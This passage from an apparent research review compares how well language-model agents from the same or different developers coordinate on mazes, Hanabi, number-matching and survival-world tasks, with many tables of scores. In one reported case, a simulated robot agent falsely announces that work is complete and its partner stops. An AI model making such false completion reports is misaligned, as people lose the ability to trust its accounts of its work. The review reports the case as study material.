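| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
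| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

No mixed pair fell below the midpoint. The mixed pairs averaged 0.74, while the four models averaged 0.67 with their own copies. Part of this difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4, whose copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the scoring software did not account for. Without Claude, the averages are 0.75 for mixed pairs and 0.74 for copies.

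Programs from different companies failed about half the time in the lamp game, but in the maze, where the agents could talk, these four models did not do measurably worse with partners from other companies. The midpoint is only a rough benchmark, because a strong partner can correct a weak one's mistakes and hide some misunderstandings. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which played only with models from their own companies.

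Weaker models did do somewhat better with partners from their own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same when paired with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39). The next table shows how each did with a stronger Google or OpenAI model, averaged over which model went first.

| Stronger model | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.53 |
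| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Each stronger model did better with the weaker model from its own company. The gaps are modest relative to the scores' margins of error, which range from 0.04 to 0.08, and the pattern has exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with Flash-Lite than the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to Pro's short messages, which worked well between copies of Pro but didn't give a weaker partner enough help.

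Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together (0.30) than either did with a copy of itself. So working around differences through conversation seems to depend on noticing them, which weaker models often can't do.

### How often agents disagreed

The researchers also had language models label disagreements, which occurred in about half of the conversations. The odds of a disagreement between copies of the same model were 0.60 times the odds between different models of similar strength. For example, if the different models disagreed half the time, copies would disagree about 38% of the time.

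When a conversation contained a disagreement, copies of the same model were about as likely as mixed pairs to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of a message (odds ratio 0.97), but less likely to be arguing about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall (odds ratio 0.66). Different models therefore seem to have the same kinds of misunderstanding as copies, but more often, because they disagree more overall. The 0.97 is uncertain because the two models that labelled the disputes agreed only moderately on which ones were about strategy or meaning.

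Fewer disagreements do not necessarily mean better understanding. Grok 3 mini did well with weaker partners partly because it argued with them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected to a move, Grok 3 mini rechecked the relevant part of the map and asked Gemini to confirm it, and Gemini corrected itself. Two agents that had both overlooked the same wall might have agreed at once and walked into it.

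### One clear opening message

Which model spoke first made a large difference for some pairs. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

Davidson and colleagues found a likely cause in the conversations. GPT-4.1 mini adopted the row-and-column system when o3 introduced it, but o3 also partly imitated GPT-4.1 mini. When GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, started the conversation, o3 still suggested coordinates, but it did not try to establish the full map and planned only the next move.

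The theory of cheap talk leaves open whose convention two agents should follow. In practice, the second speaker tended to imitate the first, which settled the question. Unlike the agents in the naming games, these agents don't need to have met before. But an agent that copies its partner's clear coordinate system will also copy a vague way of working.

The researchers then used o3 only to start the conversation. It talked with a weak model for two to eight turns before another copy of the weak model replaced it. A single message from o3 raised scores substantially for both GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have given a complete route. The benefit came from its clear coordinate system and shared frame of reference, which a model from another company could follow.

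The reverse arrangement worked less well. When two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the two had already talked. A developer that cannot choose its partner's model could therefore benefit from using its best model for the first message and a cheaper one afterwards.

### Thirty-two tasks and four ways to fail

Mazes depend heavily on describing locations, which might make misunderstandings unusually common. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 32 tasks with 11 models from seven developers. They defined the tax as one agent's score when given the whole problem minus the score of two copies given half each. They ran each task 50 times per model and allowed up to 50 exchanges per conversation.

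| Kind of task | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes and street maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational, such as family trees and networks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraint puzzles, such as meeting schedules | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent that received both halves lost only 0.03 to 0.05, so combining two partial descriptions was not very hard in itself. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to work together to combine them. Overall, pairs scored about 28% lower than a single agent. The weakest models lost about half of the single-agent score, and the strongest lost far less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

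Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four stages of a conversation.

1. **Unsupported claims.** Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared a street map on which only one of them could see walls. That agent listed several walls with their rows and columns swapped, although it was reading its own map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around walls that weren't there.
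2. **Missing questions.** Two copies of GPT-4o mini each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues and never asked each other for one. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
3. **No combined picture.** Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro ended a maze after four messages, having agreed on one move without putting their maps together.
4. **No recalculation.** Another DeepSeek agent wrote out a combined map with a wall in one cell, then proposed a route through that cell and ended the task in the same message. Its partner had no chance to check.

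About two thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more of these stages, while 13% showed none of the four problems.

The researchers then added four rules to the agents' instructions. Agents had to give the source of every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and show their recalculation before finishing. The rules recovered 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The agents used fewer turns, but their conversations were about 43% longer in characters.

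With one rule removed at a time, the recovery fell to 10% without the recalculation rule and 18% without the question rule. It was 28% without the rule on sources and 36% without the rule on combining information. The margins of error are wide, but the recalculation and question rules seem to have contributed most to the recovery.

### Mixed pairs across the 32 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairings, each combining the weak GPT-4.1 nano with a strong model. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 when paired with a copy of itself.

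| Strong model | With its own copy | Midpoint with GPT-4.1 nano | Strong model opens | GPT-4.1 nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All three pairings scored above the midpoint, as most of the maze pairs did. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, did no better together than the two cross-company pairings, even though GPT-5 was the strongest of the three partners. The study had only one same-company pairing, so it could have missed a modest advantage for models from the same company.

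Speaking order mattered less than in the mazes. The only noticeable difference was that GPT-5's pairing did better when the weaker model spoke first, the opposite of the maze result. Having the stronger model speak first may therefore help in mazes but not in collaboration generally.

Mixed pairs asked each other more questions than copies did on spatial and relational tasks, perhaps because their differences made gaps in understanding more obvious. They failed at the same four stages as copies. Sun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the copies' conversations, using features such as length and how often agents agreed. It predicted the losses of mixed pairs almost as well as those of copies on new tasks, which suggests that both kinds of pair lose points for much the same reasons.

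### Different conventions or poor checking

Davidson and colleagues link low scores to poor grounding, and Sun and colleagues blame all four stages, from unsupported claims to missing recalculation. Neither study measured how much of the loss comes from differences between models' conventions, but the results suggest that these account for the smaller part. Pairs of copies, which have the same training, still lost 28% of their score on average, and mixed pairs did not generally lose more than their members' own-copy scores would suggest. The four added rules recovered more than a third of the loss without telling agents which notation to use. Comparing copies with mixed pairs does not completely isolate the effect of conventions, since even two copies of Grok 3 clashed over rows and columns. A cleaner test, which neither study ran, would give some pairs a fixed notation and let others choose,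 for both copies and mixed pairs.

Other experiments show agents failing to notice or correct errors. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone, such as finding the differences between two versions of a picture. The pairs' success rate was 60.5%. Unsuccessful agents often repeated a strategy that had already failed, even after feedback. Instructions aimed at the most common problems raised the success rate to 70.5%, but both agents received them, which might not happen when the agents come from two different companies.

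People repair misunderstandings much better than models do. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), two partners saw different views of the same room and had to build a shared picture of it by talking. Human pairs corrected faulty reasoning in 79% of cases, compared with 28% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Reliable repair matters more than how often the first message is clear, because it lets partners understand each other even if they start with different conventions.

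Agents can even do worse when they can talk than when they can't. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) describes a case in which one simulated household robot announced that a stage of the work was complete when it was not. Its partner confirmed this, and both stopped. When the same agents could not talk, they kept working and finished the remaining steps. A shared vocabulary would not have helped, because the message was clear but false, and the partner needed to check the work itself.

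In both collaboration studies, every agent knew that its partner held the missing half, so the studies did not test choices that agents do not think to discuss, such as a file's name.

### Failures in larger systems

The same problems appear when more than two agents work on a job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of work by seven popular systems, which failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how common each kind is.

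| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

The largest category in the second group concerns a single agent whose actions don't match its reasoning, so the group as a whole doesn't measure incompatible conventions. Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%) together account for only 9.5% of failures. A clash over rows and columns would probably count as a failure to ask for clarification. Each system also ran on one model at a time, so the percentages don't show how common misunderstandings between different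 companies' models would be.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, included mixed teams. They examined 3,211 debates in which groups of open models discussed a question over several rounds and ended with the wrong answer. In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or to accept a correction. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but a mistaken framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

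Among the failed debates, same-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more recovery failures. Pitre and colleagues suggest that copies of one model understand each other easily but share blind spots, so no agent challenges a wrong assumption. These figures cover how teams failed, not how often, so they cannot show which kind of team a developer should prefer.

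## Same-model and mixed-model teams compared

Two different models may score low together because their conventions conflict, or because one of them is bad at the task and would do badly with any partner. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to compare the mixed pair's score with the score each model gets when paired with a copy of itself.

Suppose two pairs of models each score 3 out of 10 on the same task.

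| Pair | First model with its copy | Second model with its copy | Midpoint | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

A and B do as well together as their individual abilities suggest, so their low score comes entirely from weakness at the task, and better models would raise it. C and D are both good at the task but lose 6 points when paired. This loss is due entirely to incompatibility, so they need a common convention.

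The midpoint is not always the right benchmark. Suppose a task succeeds only if both partners do their own part, and a model does its part with the same probability whoever its partner is. If that probability is s for one model and t for the other, copies succeed with probability s² and t², and the mixed pair succeeds with probability

s × t = √(s² × t²)

The mixed pair's expected score here is the geometric mean of the two own-copy scores. With s = 0.9 and t = 0.3, the copies score 0.81 and 0.09 and the mixed pair scores 0.27. That is well below the midpoint of 0.45, even though the two models are compatible. A mixed pair that scores below both own-copy scores is better evidence of incompatibility, because the weakness of one model alone would leave the pair's score between them, whether the benchmark is the geometric mean or the midpoint.

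Comparing same-model and mixed-model games also doesn't measure compatibility when the models are opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work together against the rest. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against copies of itself. The other models were presumably easier to fool, so the difference isn't evidence that GPT-5-mini works well with them.

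### Hanabi

Hanabi is a demanding test of conventions because players can tell each other little. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play it in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, depending on the number of players and how much help the prompt gave. Experienced people score about 18 to 23, and the best specialist programs score more than 23.

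The researchers then mixed two models, in a version where each player had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew. Teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams, each with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini, had an average between those two scores. Even when Grok took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points, nearly half the average gap between the two models.

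This looks like weakness rather than incompatibility. By contrast, the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained through self-play did very badly when paired with one another. But Ramesh and colleagues call their result preliminary, and it rests on a single pairing. In the larger teams most players were copies of o4-mini, so few exchanges were between different models. All players also used the same scaffold, while agents from two companies might use different ones. Other models could be less compatible, since they played in different styles even with identical prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two of the team's three lives, while Grok 3 Mini rarely lost any.

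The mixed teams may also have held up because language models use few conventions in Hanabi, which would leave little to clash. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, offer a way to measure this. For each card that somebody plays, they calculate the chance that it fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtract how often such plays actually fail:

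convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. After ruling out the cards in view, there are eight cards it could be, three of which can be played now. Based only on the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, the chance that playing it fails is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players succeed with such cards nearly every time, they must be getting information from something else, such as which hint their partner chose and when.

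| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26 |
| A person, with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16 |
| Two rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −1 |
| Level 1 agent with its own copy | 7.8% | 6.3% | +2 |
| Level 1 agents from separate training runs | 7.7% | 6.5% | +1 |
| Level 5 agent with its own copy | 24.1% | 2.4% | +22 |

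The last three rows show agents trained by off-belief learning. At level 1, an agent reads hints almost literally. Each higher level assumes a partner from the level below and infers more from its moves. Level 1 agents from separate training runs failed hardly more often than copies of the same agent did, because they relied little on conventions.

People's games with AI partners show what a clash looks like. Among experienced players, cards that no hint had pointed to were expected to fail 69% of the time but failed only 22% of the time. When people played such cards with an AI partner, the expected failure rate was 72% and the actual rate was 84%, probably because they were reading meaning into moves that had none. People's plays failed 14% of the time with a program that reasoned about intentions and 34% of the time with one that did not, although the literal risk was about the same.

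A positive gap does not prove that partners share a convention, because a partner who only points to playable cards also produces one. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. None of the AI players was a language model, but the measure could be applied to the 1,520 annotated games by language models that Ramesh and colleagues have released. If the gap in those games is near zero, the mixed teams' good result would be little evidence of whether the two models' conventions agree.

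The scoring rule may also hide incompatibility between teammates. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that lost all its lives keep its points. When Fukushima and colleagues scored games this way, people with AI partners averaged 12.1 points and pairs of programs averaged 11.7. When a team that lost all its lives scored zero instead, the human-AI teams did worse, averaging 7.2 points to the programs' 10.7.

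### Correcting a shared error without talking

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, tested mixed groups on a simpler game. Each player picks a number, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. Players have 15 rounds and cannot talk or see one another's numbers. After each round they learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

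The table shows how many games groups of two or three players solved. For these results, the models had to answer without first reasoning step by step. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked them to reason.

| Group | Told the exact error | Told only "too high" or "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 86% |
| Copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 93% |
| Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 70% |
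| Copies of Llama 3.3 | 41% | 68% |
| Mixed groups | 14% | 80% |

With vague feedback, the mixed groups did about as well as the average of the three models. With exact feedback, they did far worse than any of the three, with either prompt. Llama's weakness does not explain this result, because Gemini and DeepSeek also did worse together than with copies of themselves. If unsolved games are counted as 15 rounds, pairs of Gemini and DeepSeek needed 12.2 rounds on average, whereas small groups of Gemini copies needed 7.2 and small groups of DeepSeek copies needed 8.5.

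One possible cause is that the models correct errors by different rules. If two players are 20 short and each adds half the error, they hit the target. If one adds half and the other adds all of it, they overshoot by 10, and their next correction goes too far the other way. Copies of the same model often responded alike, which would help them when their rule suited the group's size. With vague feedback, players have no exact error to divide, so differences between the rules would matter less.

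The small mixed groups ended their failed games only 1.5 away from the target on average. At that point one player has to change their number slightly while the others keep theirs, and nothing in the game determines which player that should be. People sometimes solved this by keeping the same number for a whole game, which no language model did.

In groups of four or more, mixed teams never solved a game with exact feedback. Teams made up only of Llama copies solved almost none either, so the mixed teams could have failed because of model weakness rather than incompatibility. The results from smaller groups are much better evidence of incompatibility, though all three models are now old.

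### Acting together in a survival world

Newer models also lost some performance when mixed. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of three agents in a simulated world where they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks need two or three agents to act at the same time, or one agent to finish what another has just begun. Each agent has a speciality and can send messages at every step.

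The next table gives the share of the available coordination reward that each team earned in the hardest setting. The mixed-team scores are derived from the differences the researchers report.

| Mixed team | Weakest member with its copies | Average of the members with their copies | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 in three sizes | 3.2% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
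| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | 4.2% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 4.2% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 8.8% | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| The same models, with Gemini as miner | 8.8% | 11.9% | 8.6% |

All six teams scored below their members' average, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six scored above their members' average on tasks that need no coordination, so mixing had not made the agents worse in general.

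Some of the shortfall probably comes from weak individual models rather than incompatibility. If a job fails whenever one agent fails, the geometric mean is the fairer benchmark, and using it cuts the average shortfall to about 2.4 points. That figure is rough because the scores are shares of a reward, not probabilities. Only the team with Gemini as warrior fell clearly below its weakest member. Changing the roles recovered most of that loss, so testing a single arrangement of roles can give the wrong idea of whether models are compatible.

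Communication may partly explain the mixed teams' low scores. When the researchers stopped copies of Gemini from talking, their score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B copies fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. The mixed team with Gemini as warrior could talk but scored 5.0%, about the same as the Gemini copies that could not. Gemini's messages also dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (36% against 22%). Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have to align how they communicate and how far ahead they plan, but they did not test this. Most of the mixed teams played only ten games.

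In the mazes, mixed pairs of everyday models from four companies did no worse on average than pairs of identical models, although two weaker models did worse together than each did with a copy of itself. Agents in the mazes moved only after both had agreed, so they could clear up misunderstandings before acting. In the survival world, two agents that mean slightly different things by "now" fail to act at the right time.

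### Strong models guiding weak ones

*Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models by strength. The strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the weak ones were versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Two strong models | Two weak models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
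| School mathematics | 79% | 52% | 45% |
| Short programs | 79% | 40% | 36.5% |
| Delivery routes | 83% | 69.3% | 65% |

The strong-weak pairs did worse than the weak pairs on all three tasks, which looks like incompatibility. Wang and colleagues think the weak models could not understand the strong models' complicated guidance. Their example is a rectangle 8 cm long, with a width 3 cm less than its length. A strong model set out the right steps, but the weak model that followed them gave an area of 25 instead of 40. A pair of weak models answered 64, also wrong, so the example shows only that the weak model could not do the arithmetic.

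The study groups its results by model strength and doesn't report how each model scored when paired with a copy of itself, so its results don't show whether the loss comes from mixing models or from something particular to one of them. They also conflict with the maze experiment, in which a single opening message from o3 helped weaker models a lot. Those weaker models were much more capable than the weak models in this study, and o3's message contained a clear coordinate system instead of a chain of reasoning. A strong model's help may therefore depend on whether its partner can follow it.

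### Repeated games between older models

In the earliest broad comparison, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models from 2022 and 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models) play many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds. The models did well when self-interest was enough, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and badly when they had to coordinate.

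The models did worst in the Battle of the Sexes, the matching game in which each player prefers a different outcome. The table gives the share of rounds in which three of the models matched.

| Pair | First model with its copy | Second model with its copy | First model as player 1 | Second model as player 1 | Average together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
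| GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude 2 and Llama 2 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 were clearly incompatible. They matched in every round when GPT-4 was player 1 and in none when the roles were reversed. Llama 2 always chose the option player 1 prefers, whichever player it was, and GPT-4 as player 2 always chose the option player 2 prefers. Llama 2 had a perfect score with its copy because it always made the same choice, perhaps by taking the option listed first. Across all five models, copies of the same model matched 66% of the time and mixed pairs 53%.

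GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the options, but it did not act on its predictions. When the researchers told it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it matched Llama 2 every time and Claude 2 85% of the time, although neither partner had new instructions. With this instruction, it also matched human partners more often.

Buscemi and colleagues tested later models on this game in 2025 and found that they still differed. Cobben and colleagues tested newer models on choices without conflicting preferences, where mixing models caused a smaller loss of about 7.5 percentage points. This is only loose evidence of progress because the tasks differ.

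### All the mixed-model results

The first table lists only scores for mixed-model teams. Hayler and colleagues also tested models with themselves. For their games, the benchmark is the safe option, which is worth 5 points in the lamp game and 8 in both versions of Tiny Hanabi. In the last three rows, a low score could reflect weak play, and a high score may have nothing to do with shared conventions.

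| Task | Models | Mixed score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp game, one move at a time | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 | 2.9 points (safe option: 5) | Hayler and colleagues |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed, as programs | Five companies' models | 9.5 of 10 | Hayler and colleagues |
| Tiny Hanabi, as programs | Five companies' models | 6.5 of 10 | Hayler and colleagues |
| Same answer to 75 prompts | Five companies' models | 43% | Ihle |
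| Stag hunt after one word each | Four companies' models | 96.7% | Madmoun and Lahlou |
| Agreeing on a new Korean name | Four models | 31 of 32 sessions | *KoAGE* |

The second table sets the remaining results beside scores for same-model teams. Where the two members' scores differ widely, the table gives both.

| Task | Models | Same-model score | Mixed score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming things, merely picking | 16 models | 58% | 37% | Ballestero and colleagues |
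| Naming things, trying to match | 16 models | 72% | 53% | Ballestero and colleagues |
| Matching on one of two options | Several companies' models | 80% | About 72% | Cobben and colleagues |
| Similarity of open-ended answers | 23 open models | 0.86 | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Lamp game, as programs | Five companies' models | 2.4 (separate programs) | −0.5 | Hayler and colleagues |
| Ten rounds with levers, as programs | Five companies' models | 96 (same program) | 25 | Hayler and colleagues |
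| Clearing a path for an ambulance | GPT-3.5 trained on two sets of rules | 95% (untrained) | 22% | Hammond and colleagues |
| Mazes | Four companies' models | 0.67 | 0.74 | Davidson and colleagues |
| Mazes | o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 and 0.39 | 0.70 | Davidson and colleagues |
| Mazes | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 and 0.39 | 0.30 | Davidson and colleagues |
| 32 tasks with split information | GPT-4.1 nano with three strong models | 0.61 (midpoint) | 0.73 | Sun and colleagues |
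| Hanabi | Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini | 14.9 and 11.3 | In between | Ramesh and colleagues |
| Reaching a hidden total, exact feedback | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 | 70%, 64% and 41% | 14% | Maini and colleagues |
| Reaching a hidden total, vague feedback | The same three | 93%, 70% and 68% | 80% | Maini and colleagues |
| Coordination in a survival world | Six teams of three | 9.6% | 6.3% | Tessera and colleagues |
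| School mathematics | Strong and weak models | 79% and 52% (by strength) | 45% | Wang and colleagues |
| Battle of the Sexes | Five models from 2022–23 | 66% | 53% | Akata and colleagues |
| Winning as werewolves | GPT-5-mini against others | 37% | 89% (different opponents) | *SocialGym* |
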